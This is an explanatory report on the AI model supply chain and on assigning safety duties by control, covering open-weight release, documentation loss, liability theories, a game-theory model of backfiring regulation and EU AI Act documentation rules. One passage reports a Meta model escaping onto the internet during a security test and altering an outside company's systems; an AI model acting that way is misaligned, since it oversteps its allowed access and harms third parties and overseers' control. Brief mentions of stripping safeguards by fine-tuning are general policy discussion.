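# Assigning AI Safety Duties by Control: Who in the Model Supply Chain Can Document, Test, Disclose and Preserve Provenance

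## The model supply chain and what each actor holds

An AI model like those behind chatbots is essentially a file of billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone with a copy can run or alter the model. Few models go directly from the organisation that trained them to their users. Cloud companies run them and charge for access, websites offer them for download, firms retrain them for narrower jobs and sell the result, and hobbyists shrink them to fit on a laptop. Together, these organisations and people make up the model's supply chain.

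*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the supply chain as a network, in which a company can supply others in one relationship and depend on them in another. It uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organisations, but it undercounts the links because private deals leave no public document. The proposal that safety duties should follow control first needs an inventory of this network, covering what a released model consists of and who can see, change or stop what.

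### What changes hands

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b package, released in August 2025, is a good example because the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes its contents. The package contains nearly 117 billion weights and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered pieces (tokens) that the model works on. It also contains a prompt template, a fixed layout whose markers show where each message begins and who wrote it. OpenAI warns that the model performs best only if whoever runs it follows this layout. The release comes with a permissive licence (Apache 2.0), a separate usage policy, and the model card, which records how OpenAI built the model and the results of its tests.

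Releasing a model's weights passes on only some of its safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from doing harm. Some safeguards are in the weights, such as a trained habit of refusing certain requests. Others surround the model, such as filters that check its inputs and outputs. OpenAI runs safeguards of the second kind on its own services, and the gpt-oss model card says businesses may have to build their own equivalents. OpenAI calls the document a model card rather than a system card because, it explains, other people will build the systems. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone holding the weights can switch such a filter off, though it still helps against accidental misuse.

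Developers who release a model's weights mostly keep the training data as well, which is why specialists say "open-weight" where the press often says "open source". *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025 on Hugging Face, the largest model repository.

Whatever does go into the package can get lost or altered later. The tokenizer and template are easy to get wrong, because a model with the wrong ones still produces text. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a case involving Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. In one test, Moonshot's own service for the model made 1,286 tool calls (requests to run an outside program) without a formatting error. When an engineer loaded the published weights into vLLM, a widely used program for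 running models, the first results were "broken". Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* argues that the knowledge needed to run open weights correctly must be open too, so Moonshot now offers other companies a test suite for checking their set-ups.

The weights can also change while the model's name stays the same. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that this creates a new file, which keeps the old name but can behave differently. A family name such as "Qwen3" therefore does little to identify a model. According to the handbook *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), changing the repository revision, tokenizer, template, weight format or serving software version can shift a measured result.

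Documentation is lost faster than code as models are reused and modified. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared each parent model with the models derived from it. The parent's model card was on average about twice as long as the child's. The licence had changed in about 15% of pairs, usually from restrictive to looser terms, and sometimes in violation of the original licence. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 95.8% of models labelled with a permissive licence lacked the licence text. Where a model did include complete notices, only 5.75% of the applications built on it kept them.

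Lost restrictions on use matter more for safety than missing licence text, which is mainly a copyright problem. The restrictions may be the only place where a developer has stated what the model must not do. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that only 0.4% of software projects kept the obligations that came with AI-specific licences containing such restrictions. Many models never had these restrictions. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found a usage policy for only 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models.

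### One model, six pairs of hands

In an invented example, a developer trains a language model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text and publishes the weights. A cloud company copies them to its own machines and sells access. A repository offers the files for download. A volunteer working under a pseudonym quantises the model from 16 bits per weight to 4, which cuts the file from about 16 gigabytes to about 4, and uploads the smaller version. A start-up fine-tunes the original, which means training it further on a small set of examples, here customer-service conversations. It sells the result as a support assistant to a retailer, which uses it to answer shoppers.

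| Actor | In the example | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: trains a model and decides whether and how to release it | The company that trained the model | Training data and its own test results | Everything before release; afterwards, only new versions | The release, until it happens |
| Hosted provider: runs a model on its own computers and gives access to it | The cloud company | Requests, answers and customer accounts, within the limits of its contracts | Weight format, template, filters, the version it serves | A request, an account or the whole service |
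| Distributor: offers weights for download without running the model | The repository | Uploaded files, their documentation, download counts | Listings, labels, conditions of access | Further downloads from its own site |
| Commercial modifier: changes someone else's model and offers the result to customers | The start-up | Its training examples, its tests, its customers' complaints | Weights, instructions and filters in its product | Sales of the product, and access to it if the start-up also runs it |
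| Deployer: uses an AI system in its own work | The retailer | What the assistant does for real shoppers | Settings, staff supervision, which of its systems the assistant can reach | Its own use |
| Informal distributor: passes on weights without a contract with the developer or a business built on it | The volunteer | The file and perhaps its download count | The file and its description | Its own upload |

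The cloud company has more power over the model's behaviour than its customers may realise. *Token Arena* (2026) measured 19 services that all offered gpt-oss-120b, and the best and worst scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, were 9.5 points apart. *DiFR* (2025) is closer to the invented case. It compared several companies' services running Llama 3.1 8B, a real model of the same size, with a reference copy, and some differed from the reference much more than others. Heavy quantisation could explain a high difference score, but so could a harmless difference in tokenizer or template, and an outsider can't tell which from the score alone. Even a government customer has this problem. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French state's model-comparison site, acknowledges that some hosts may serve lower-precision versions without disclosing it.

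The repository is in nearly the opposite position, because it can inspect every file but learns nothing about what people do with them. Calling both businesses "hosting" hides this difference. Tse and colleagues nonetheless count repositories and the companies further down the chain as the main remaining points of control once weights are public. They caution that restrictions on an original model do not reliably carry over to uploaded modified copies.

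What the start-up and the retailer know is lopsided in a different way. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that developers know their models' limitations and typical failures but cannot know how others will use them. The organisation at the far end understands the use best and may never hear about the failures. The firm in between is often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, yet it does the tailoring for the setting in which harm would occur. (Reed and colleagues call this middle firm the "deployer". The EU's AI Act uses the word for the organisation that uses the system, and so does the table.)

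Repackaging, as the volunteer does, accounts for a large share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues attribute over 22% of recent Hugging Face downloads to three groups that convert other people's models into more convenient formats. Real model families also grow well beyond six parties. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 derivatives, across five generations, from a single IBM Granite model.

### Closed and open-weight release

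If the developer in the example had kept its weights private, most of the table's rows would merge into one. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights and lets customers use the model only through a service, usually its own. The same company then knows the training data, monitors requests, adjusts the filters, suspends abusive accounts and replaces a faulty version for all users at once. The retailer still decides how to use the assistant. The start-up can still build a product on the model, but the developer can switch that model off.

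Even so, a closed developer's control has gaps. Tse and colleagues note that the developer sees little of what customers finally do with the answers, and that customers who pay to fine-tune a hosted model can override its safeguards. Outsiders must also take the developer's word for much of what happens inside the service. For example, the *compar:IA* team cannot tell whether a closed service's answer comes from the model alone or from extra processing around it.

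An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are public. In its gpt-oss model card, OpenAI warns that a determined attacker could retrain the model to bypass its refusals, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. The developer also can no longer see how the model is used. If it finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, the old one keeps running wherever users don't replace it. But open release also lets outside researchers examine the model directly, hospitals run it without sending patient data elsewhere, and speakers of a less common language adapt it without waiting for the developer to do so.

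An open-weight model can still be controlled after release, and who controls it depends on how it reaches the user. When the cloud company hosts the 8-billion-weight model, it has nearly the same power to monitor use and refuse requests as a closed developer has. The retailer's shoppers use the model through whatever filters the start-up built. Only a person who runs the volunteer's 4-gigabyte file at home uses the model with no one else able to intervene. The only safeguard left in that case is the refusals trained into the weights, which may not last.

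Developers can also move a model from closed to open in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework of Tse and colleagues, released its GLM-5.3 model this way in 2026. Vetted security partners tested it first, then the company offered wider access through a hosted service, and finally it published the weights. A staged release gives the developer time to find problems while it still has full control, but publishing the weights is as irreversible as in any other open release.

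### The Partnership on AI map

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, made an early attempt to list these roles. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, July 2024) presents the results of a workshop it held that April with GitHub, the code-sharing site. The paper maps the chain from suppliers of computing power and data, through model providers, "model hubs and hosting services", "model adapters and optimizers" and application developers, to distribution platforms and users. The map also shows companies that test and evaluate models alongside every stage.

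The authors then considered which of four actors (model providers, adapters, hosting services and application developers) should carry out each of 15 safety measures. For filtering training data, for instance, they name the model provider first and the adapter second. One harm can call for action by several actors, as in their example of sexual images made without the subject's consent. The provider can screen such material out of the training data, and an adapter can add filters. A hosting service can ban models built to make such images, and an application developer can detect the images and let users report them.

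The map's outline still holds up, but two of its rows blur distinctions that matter for assigning duties. The row for "model hubs and hosting services" includes both GitHub, which shares files, and Civitai, which lets people run models on its site. Only services that run models can see requests. Srikumar and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that a hub that runs models can monitor use much as an application developer can. The adapter row covers anyone who optimises a model for different hardware, which would include the volunteer, but all its examples are established organisations or research projects. The label "distribution platforms" also needs care, because it refers to social networks and app stores, not repositories.

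The paper also warns that many companies fit more than one row. Hugging Face both shares models and runs them, so it is a distributor to some users and a hosted provider to others. Scale AI is listed both as a supplier of data services and as a firm that helps others modify models. Cen and colleagues count OpenAI as a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot.

A company's powers can therefore differ from one of its models to another. OpenAI is both the developer and the hosted provider of ChatGPT, so it can cut off a user the same day. It released the weights of gpt-oss simultaneously on Hugging Face and through Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Microsoft is the company that can cut off a customer who misuses gpt-oss on Azure's servers, but neither Microsoft, OpenAI nor Hugging Face can cut off someone who misuses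 a downloaded copy on a private machine.

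## The case for assigning duties by control, and its objections

The proposal to assign safety duties by control holds that each actor in the supply chain should be responsible for the steps it can take, change or stop. For example, OpenAI could obey a law that required it to test its next model before publishing the weights, but a law that ordered it to stop people from misusing gpt-oss on their own computers would achieve little, because OpenAI has no way to do that.

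### What factual control means

Factual control is the actual power to make, change or stop something, regardless of contract or job title. European data-protection law uses a similar idea, placing most duties on the "controller" of personal data, which is whoever in fact decides why and how to process the data. According to *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023), the EU's highest court has consistently put the facts above the contract when applying this test. A company that influences what happens to the data can be a controller even if it never sees the data, and using someone else's platform does not exempt it. But a controller is not normally responsible for parts of the chain before or after those it influences.

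Contracts can be misleading about who has this power. Companies that sell AI as an online service typically call themselves "processors", a label for firms that only follow a customer's instructions. But the customer may be a small business that accepted a contract it could not negotiate and cannot see how the system works, while the provider largely determines what the customer's product can do. The provider's actual role should override the label, but as Cobbe and colleagues point out, someone first has to bring a lawsuit or open an investigation.

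Control applies to a particular step at a particular time. The start-up in the earlier example chooses the conversations it uses for fine-tuning, but it had no say over the 15 trillion tokens the developer had already used to train the model. Once the developer published the weights, it could no longer decide whether to release them. It is therefore usually more useful to ask who can take a specific action, such as removing a file from a site, than to ask who controls the model.

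### Other grounds for a duty

Control is one of four principles that Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, uses to explain how the Act divides duties. The others are foreseeability, benefit and capability. Foreseeability assigns duties to whoever can reasonably anticipate a harm. Benefit assigns them to whoever profits from the AI, on the reasoning that polluters should pay. Capability assigns them to whoever has the expertise, money and technical access to carry them out.

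Accident law offers another test. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided it at the lowest cost. That party need not control the step at which the harm occurs, because preventing the harm at another step may cost less.

These tests often agree but can diverge, as a few invented cases show. Suppose the volunteer's 4-bit version of the model refuses dangerous requests less often than the original does. The volunteer controls the file, but the developer is more likely to foresee the problem and has the staff and equipment to test for it. Nobody earns much from the file, so the benefit test gives little guidance. The cheapest cost avoider may well be the developer, which could publish a tested 4-bit version and leave people with little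 reason to download the volunteer's.

Now suppose the retailer's shopping assistant tells a customer to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas. The start-up can fix the fault because it controls the assistant's training examples and filters. Assigning duties by benefit would instead make the retailer responsible, because it saves on staff by using the assistant. Benefit is a good reason to make a company compensate the customer, but it doesn't give the company the means to repair the assistant.

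In a third case, the cheapest cost avoider depends on how many businesses use a model. Teichmann illustrates capability with a model that sometimes repeats personal data from its training set. Suppose the developer can fix this for $200,000, while each business that uses the model can screen its own outputs for $2,000. If 500 businesses use the model, screening costs $1 million in total, so the developer is the cheapest cost avoider. If 50 do, screening costs $100,000, so the businesses are. Control doesn't determine who should have the duty in either scenario, because the developer controls the training and each business controls its own outputs.

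When it is unclear whether the developer or a firm that fine-tuned the model should fix a problem, Teichmann suggests asking who has both control over that aspect of the model and the capability to address it. This test helps when one actor has both, but not in the case of the volunteer's file, where the volunteer has the control and the developer has the capability.

### The argument and its advocates

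The case for assigning duties by control rests on four premises:

1. No one should owe what they cannot do.
2. Whoever controls a step can prevent harm there most cheaply.
3. Outsiders can observe who controls what.
4. An actor that controls a step will perform a duty placed on it there.

The claim that no one should have a duty they cannot fulfill is a moral one. The others are about how supply chains work, and evidence can count against them.

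Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, applied the argument to open-weight models in *Responsibility follows control* (July 2026). He would hold model creators responsible for testing and release decisions, and distributors for showing where files came from and that nobody has tampered with them. Product builders would be responsible for what their systems may access and do, and users for deliberate misuse. Drupal divides responsibility in the same way. Someone who uses Drupal to run a fraudulent website is responsible for the fraud. The Drupal project is responsible for how it handles reports of security flaws, which it keeps private while it prepares a fix.

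Buytaert also draws a comparison with road safety. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet government standards, and drivers must pass a test. Bars need licences, which they can lose, and in many American states a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer may be liable for harm the customer later causes. The comparison shows that several actors can have duties concerning the same accident without excusing one another. It is less convincing on enforcement, because police can stop cars and inspectors can visit bars, but nobody inspects the models on home computers.

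The trade group BSA, which represents business software companies, takes a similar position in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* (June 2026). It distinguishes developers, "integrators" (companies that build a model into their own software) and deployers, and like Reed and colleagues, it notes that each knows things the others do not. BSA argues that each company's responsibilities should fit its role, because a rule that ignores these differences would require companies to do things outside their control. BSA had already said in 2025 that integrators should tell the next company in the chain about the changes they make, leaving out sensitive details.

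Many of BSA's members build on models that other companies trained, so they have an interest in keeping duties with the developer. That doesn't make BSA's argument wrong, but a role is only a rough guide to control. BSA's three roles leave out repositories and volunteers, and they don't distinguish a company that runs a model from one that only supplies it. BSA also cites privacy law's distinction between controllers and processors as a precedent, but Cobbe and colleagues use the same distinction to show how a legal role can hide who has the power.

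### Control given up by choice

Lawmakers have sometimes written duties that the people bound by them could not perform. Cobbe and colleagues found an example in the draft of the EU's AI Act that they examined in 2023. A customer who used an AI service for a purpose its provider had not intended could have become responsible for the whole underlying system, including how the provider had trained and tested it. The customer could not have complied, and Cobbe and colleagues feared that customers would pretend to, while the company that had built the system would owe nothing. Brown's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) likewise warns that small British firms selling directly to customers may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. Lawmakers, including California's, have since had to rewrite rules because the parties bound by them lacked the necessary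 control.

Sometimes, though, an actor lacks control because of its own decision. An open-weight developer cannot monitor or withdraw its model because it chose to publish the weights. Teichmann attributes the AI Act's lighter treatment of open models partly to this loss of control, which shifts the burden to whoever deploys the model. If losing control were enough to remove a duty, a developer could escape its duties by publishing its weights.

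The reply is that the developer has control before release, when it chooses the training data, runs the tests, writes the documentation and decides whether to publish. A principle based on control can therefore place the developer's heaviest duties in that period and require more care from a developer that will be unable to correct its mistakes later. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, makes the point with two Meta models. During a security test, the closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a misconfiguration and altered an outside company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense to excuse that model from the same tests because of a separate business decision to release its weights.

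Some people go further and attach the main duty to the release decision. Their best argument is that a mistaken release is permanent, because a developer cannot recall published weights, whereas a cloud company can suspend a customer it wrongly accepted and a start-up can repair a bad filter. Duties that apply after release also tend to miss people planning serious harm, who matter most and can avoid hosted services by running a private copy. If a model made it much easier to kill large numbers of people, the release decision could be the last point at which anyone had meaningful control. Buytaert, who favours open weights, accepts this as the strongest argument for restricting a release.

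One objection is that safety requirements for open models are pointless because users can remove the safeguards, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy replies that closed models have the same weakness, since customers can remove safeguards by fine-tuning or through distillation, which trains a new model on an existing one's answers. The comparison is weak because a customer normally fine-tunes a closed model on the developer's own service, where the developer can refuse the job or suspend the account, and distillation produces a different model while leaving the original's safeguards in place. A better reply is that the objection applies to refusals, not tests. If users can easily remove a model's refusals, the developer has more reason to find out what the model can do without them before releasing it, since a release can't be undone.

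A duty to withhold dangerous models also requires enforcement. MacCarthy argues that a ban could reach repositories such as Hugging Face and the cloud companies that run models, which would make a banned model unattractive to ordinary businesses even if copies circulated underground. He concedes that American law cannot easily reach offshore companies and looks to cooperation with China to address this. So even the release-centred view requires duties for distributors and hosted providers.

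Buytaert would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the model makes catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had crossed that threshold, though he thought one eventually would. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much to rely on the release decision to prevent harm. For a model with a new and catastrophic capability, prevention should depend almost entirely on that decision, because later duties can do so little. For a model that gives poor advice about cleaning products, the start-up and the retailer can prevent most of the harm, and withholding the weights would block far more good uses than bad ones.

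### Where prevention is cheapest

In their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing how and where people use it. Their best-known example is fraudulent email. A request for a polite message asking a colleague to open a document may be harmless or part of a fraud, and the model receives the same words either way. The danger depends on the link, the recipient and the sender's intention. Refusing all such requests would block a great deal of ordinary office work. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email filters that examine links and attachments.

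This challenges the idea that whoever controls a step can prevent harm there at the lowest cost. The developer controls the model's refusals, but the email provider may stop the fraud at a lower cost. The email provider isn't part of the AI supply chain, so duties that cover only the six kinds of actor in that chain would miss it. Buytaert makes a related point about software agents, which use a model to take actions. A model can write a command that deletes a database, but the command runs only if the people who built and configured the agent gave it the necessary access.

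The argument is strongest where the harm has to pass through a checkpoint that someone else controls, such as an email filter, a bank's fraud department or a company that makes DNA to order. It is weaker where the model's answer provides most of what the attacker lacked. The argument also allows for duties on developers, who can best discover what their models can do and warn the people who run the checkpoints.

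Harm can also come from a combination of steps. Online AI products typically give the model a "system prompt", standing instructions that the user doesn't see. *Position is Power* (2025) explains that each company in a chain can add instructions but can see only its own. Suppose the cloud company tells the model to keep its answers short, and the start-up tells it always to recommend a product. Each instruction is harmless alone, but together they might lead the model to leave out a safety warning. Reed and colleagues say that a business can be unaware of the risks in an AI system it uses because of such interactions, because suppliers keep what they know confidential, or because suppliers may not realise they have created a risk. In the example, both companies control a cause of the harm, but neither can see the whole of it. The start-up comes closest to being able to prevent it, because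 it can at least test the finished assistant.

Control without knowledge is a poor basis for a duty. Reed and colleagues draw on the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only when the same party has both the knowledge and the ability to control. Reed and colleagues would leave the main responsibility with the regulated business that uses the AI, but would also hold companies earlier in the supply chain accountable according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

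Adding a knowledge requirement creates another problem, however, because a company can choose not to find out. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that the parties who could foresee harmful AI behaviour, given time and resources, currently have the least incentive to do so. A developer that does little testing can later claim that the harm was unforeseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, rejects one version of this defence, arguing that courts would misallocate responsibility if they excused developers merely because the exact chain of events was new or obscure. For duties that apply before any harm, a sensible compromise is to require each actor to investigate the steps it controls. The developer would have to test its model for known kinds of danger, but not predict every product that might be built with it.

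### The accountability horizon

Even when duties are well designed, someone must identify who controls each step. According to Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review one another's work, most proposals for regulating algorithms assume that some party has the power to control the system. Cobbe and colleagues show why such a party may not exist, or may be hard to find. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an actor cannot see its supply chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but it may know nothing about anyone further away.

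In the invented chain, the developer may know that the cloud company runs its model but not which businesses buy access. The retailer knows the start-up and perhaps the name of the original model, but it probably can't tell whether the start-up used the developer's own file or an altered copy. The chain may also change from one use to the next. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of software that detects a face in a video and sends the image to a second company's service to identify the person. That service may rely on further suppliers, which take part only when there is a face to identify.

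The horizon is a particular problem for laws based on risk assessment. A proper assessment requires knowing how the developer built the model and how the deployer uses it. In many chains nobody knows both, so a law can require every company to do an assessment without any company being able to complete one. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that providers could check their customers' identities and purposes, as banks do, and that technical tools could track data as it moves between companies. They expect customer checks to let a provider see only a step or two further along the chain.

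Regulators and researchers also see only part of the supply chain. The network that Cen and colleagues assembled misses private deals. It best covers the area around large model providers, because their search began with 36 of them. Small firms that modify models, and the businesses that buy from them, are the hardest to see. Some kinds of control are much more visible than others. Anyone can check which account uploaded a file to a public repository, and the repository clearly has the power to remove it. Outsiders have more trouble establishing who set the filters on a hosted service, or which of two companies could have changed them.

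Laws could help companies see more of the supply chain by requiring them to exchange information, but the EU's AI Act does so only in part. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) found that the Act does not require the makers of ordinary general-purpose models and the companies that use them to tell each other about serious incidents. (The Act imposes stricter rules on models it classes as posing "systemic risk".) CERRE suggests that the omission may be meant to limit the burden on companies and to leave responsibility with those who have better information. But a developer may then never learn that its model contributed to an accident, even if only that developer can correct the cause.

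After an accident, the injured person faces the same lack of information. Mozilla (2025) proposes that companies along the chain share liability where someone can show they were at fault, and that the law ease or shift the burden of proof and make evidence easier to obtain. In some cases it would apply a stricter regime, such as product liability or strict liability. Shifting the burden of proof gives companies a reason to keep records of what they controlled, because a company without them would find it harder to defend itself.

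### How one company's duty changes another's effort

A company that controls a step may only pretend to perform its duty there, as Cobbe and colleagues feared. Even if it complies fully, other companies may respond by doing less. In Teichmann's example, if all the duties fell on the company that supplies an AI system, its customers might use the system recklessly because the supplier had certified it.

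Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study the opposite case, in which a rule for the company that adapts a model leads the original developer to cut back. Their method is game theory, the mathematics of how decision-makers respond to one another. In their basic model a developer first brings an AI product to a safety level *a*. A modifier then raises it to a final level *s*, which cannot be lower than *a*. The product earns revenue of *r* for each unit of final safety, and the developer receives a share δ of that revenue. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds:

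Developer's profit = δ*rs* − *c*₀*a*²

Modifier's profit = (1 − δ)*rs* − *c*₁(*s* − *a*)²

The constants *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Because of the squares, each additional unit costs more than the one before. Before the companies invest, a regulator can announce a floor, or minimum safety level, for the developer's version, the modifier's finished product or both. Either company can walk away if it would lose money, and then both earn nothing.

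Suppose that *r* is 4, the companies split the revenue equally, and both cost constants are 1. The developer's profit is then 2*s* − *a*², and the modifier's is 2*s* − (*s* − *a*)². The modifier moves last, so it takes *a* as given. Each unit of safety earns it 2, and its marginal cost reaches 2 once it has added 1 unit, so without any rules it adds 1 to whatever it receives. The developer expects this and chooses *a* = 1, which maximizes its profit of 2(*a* + 1) − *a*². Final safety is 2, and each company earns 3.

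Now the regulator requires the modifier's finished product to reach a safety level of 1.6, below the 2 it already reaches. If the developer responds by investing nothing, the modifier must raise safety from 0 to 1.6 by itself. That costs the modifier 2.56, which is less than its revenue of 3.2, so it stays in business. The developer also receives 3.2 and spends nothing, so its profit rises from 3 to 3.2. The modifier adds 0.6 more than before, but the developer adds 1 less, so final safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

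The same reasoning shows which floors reduce safety. If the floor is *f*, a developer that invests nothing earns 2*f*. Investing a little doesn't help the developer, because the modifier still stops at the floor. The developer compares 2*f* with the 3 it earns by investing as before, and stops investing when *f* is above 1.5. The finished product then only just meets the floor, so it is less safe than the unregulated product if *f* is below 2. Floors between 1.5 and 2 therefore reduce safety, floors below 1.5 change nothing, and floors above 2 raise safety, though mostly at the modifier's expense.

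| Floor on developer | Floor on modifier | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Modifier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| None | 2.5 | 0.26 | 2.5 | 4.93 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.1 | None | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.99 | 3.2 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

Adding a floor of 1 on the developer restores the original result, because the developer can no longer leave all the work to the modifier. With slightly higher floors of 1.1 and 2.2 on the two companies, the product is safer than without regulation and both companies earn more. They could have chosen those levels without a regulator, but neither could trust the other to keep its promise. Once the developer had done its part, the modifier would have earned more by adding less than it had agreed to. Laufer and colleagues therefore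 describe regulation as a commitment device, and suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for it.

The range of floors that backfire depends on how the companies divide the revenue. If the developer received only a tenth of it in this example, it would invest little in the first place, and only floors between 1.9 and 2 would backfire. The authors likewise find that the range widens as the developer's share grows. They prove that, with costs of this form, some floor imposed only on the modifier will backfire under any fixed division that gives both companies a share.

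The worked case leaves out bargaining. In the full game, the companies negotiate the division of revenue after they learn the floors, so a modifier that expects to do more work could demand a larger share. Bargaining does not necessarily prevent backfiring, however. The paper proves that backfiring can occur when the companies choose the division that gives them the highest combined profit, and its simulations show the same under three other common bargaining rules. In a version where companies invest in performance as well as safety, weak floors aimed mainly at the modifier could still backfire, based on tests of nearly 50,000 combinations of floors and revenue shares.

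Other simplifications matter more for real supply chains. The model treats safety as a single number that the modifier can only increase, whereas fine-tuning can remove safeguards. It also assumes that both companies know each other's costs and that the regulator detects every violation. Customers in the model pay more for a safer product, but this does not hold for every danger, since the victims of a misused AI model are often not its buyers. The model also fits free open weights poorly. In it, a developer that earns nothing from the modifier's sales would invest nothing in safety, with or without a rule. Real open-weight developers do invest, for reasons the model omits, such as reputation.

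The game therefore cannot show whether any existing law has backfired. Laufer states this limit in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East, 2026), where he compares the problem to a law that makes restaurants inspect their ingredients but imposes no duty on their suppliers. The suppliers may relax their checks because they know the restaurants must inspect everything. The game does show that a product can become less safe even when a company performs its duty perfectly. That counts against giving the whole duty to whichever company controls the finished product. It supports giving duties to every company that controls an important part of it, provided the minimum standards are high enough.

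How a regulator words the duty also matters. The modifier's floor in the game applies to the finished product, which the developer helped to make. Suppose the rule instead required the modifier to add at least 1.2 units of safety of its own. The developer could no longer shift work to the modifier by investing less, because the modifier would add 1.2 in any case. The developer would still invest 1, and final safety would rise to 2.2. This duty follows control more closely, since it covers only what the modifier does. But to enforce it, a regulator would need to know how safe the model was when the modifier received it, and the modifier can rarely establish that without the developer's help.

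## Documentation: what each actor knows and can pass on

A start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model has all of its weights, but cannot tell from them what text the developer trained it on. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) compare a fine-tuned model to a blended soup, because it is hard to work out from the finished product what went into it. Companies therefore rely on documentation to learn what others did to a model before them, some of which can only be written while the work is being done.

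### Which facts are lost for good

| Fact | Who can record it | Can anyone recover it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of the training data, and what the developer filtered out | Developer | Only in fragments, such as passages the model repeats |
| Computing power used in training | Developer | Roughly, from the model's size and the amount of training text |
| Results of tests before release | Developer | Only by repeating the tests on versions that still exist |
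| Fine-tuning examples | Commercial modifier | Only in fragments |
| Weight format, filters and hidden instructions in use on a given day | Hosted provider, or the modifier for its own product | No, once the company has changed them |
| What people asked and what the model answered | Whoever runs the model or the product | No |
| What people did with the answers | Deployer | Rarely |

The amount of computation used in training is the easiest of the developer's facts to reconstruct. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, so the invented model, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, would take about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. But an outsider can calculate this only if the developer has disclosed the number of tokens.

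Anyone with a model's published weights can repeat a test on them, but no one can repeat a test on a version the developer has deleted, such as the one from before the model learned to refuse dangerous requests. If the developer tested that version and kept no record, others can only approximate the version by trying to remove the refusals from the published model.

Information about serving settings is lost fastest. Suppose the cloud company switches the model to a lower-precision format on Monday and back on Friday. If the shopping assistant gives a customer dangerous advice on Wednesday, only the cloud company's records can show which version was running. Logging these settings costs little and raises few privacy concerns. But people type personal information into chatbots, so before keeping every conversation, a company has to weigh the value of those records against the risk of holding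 them.

Companies that later adapt a model also need to know about the developer's design choices. Hopkins and colleagues studied a simplified case in which a developer trains a model to meet a fairness standard and another firm then fine-tunes it. They proved that the firm can undo the developer's choice, but that doing so may reduce the model's performance or make the firm's own fairness goal harder to reach. A firm that doesn't know about the original choice may not understand why its fine-tuning is going badly.

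### What the EU requires developers to write down

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act makes much of the developer's share of this record compulsory. It applies to providers (normally the developers) of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models that were already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply for those models.

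A provider must keep a technical file that regulators can request and a separate set of documents for companies that want to build the model into their own systems. Annexes XI and XII of the Act list the minimum contents of each. The provider must also adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

| Information | Regulators' file | Documents for companies building on the model |
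|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, licence, architecture, number of weights | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of the training data, and how the developer prepared it | Yes, including the amount of data and checks for bias | Yes, in less detail |
| Training methods and main design choices | Yes | Not listed |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | Not listed |
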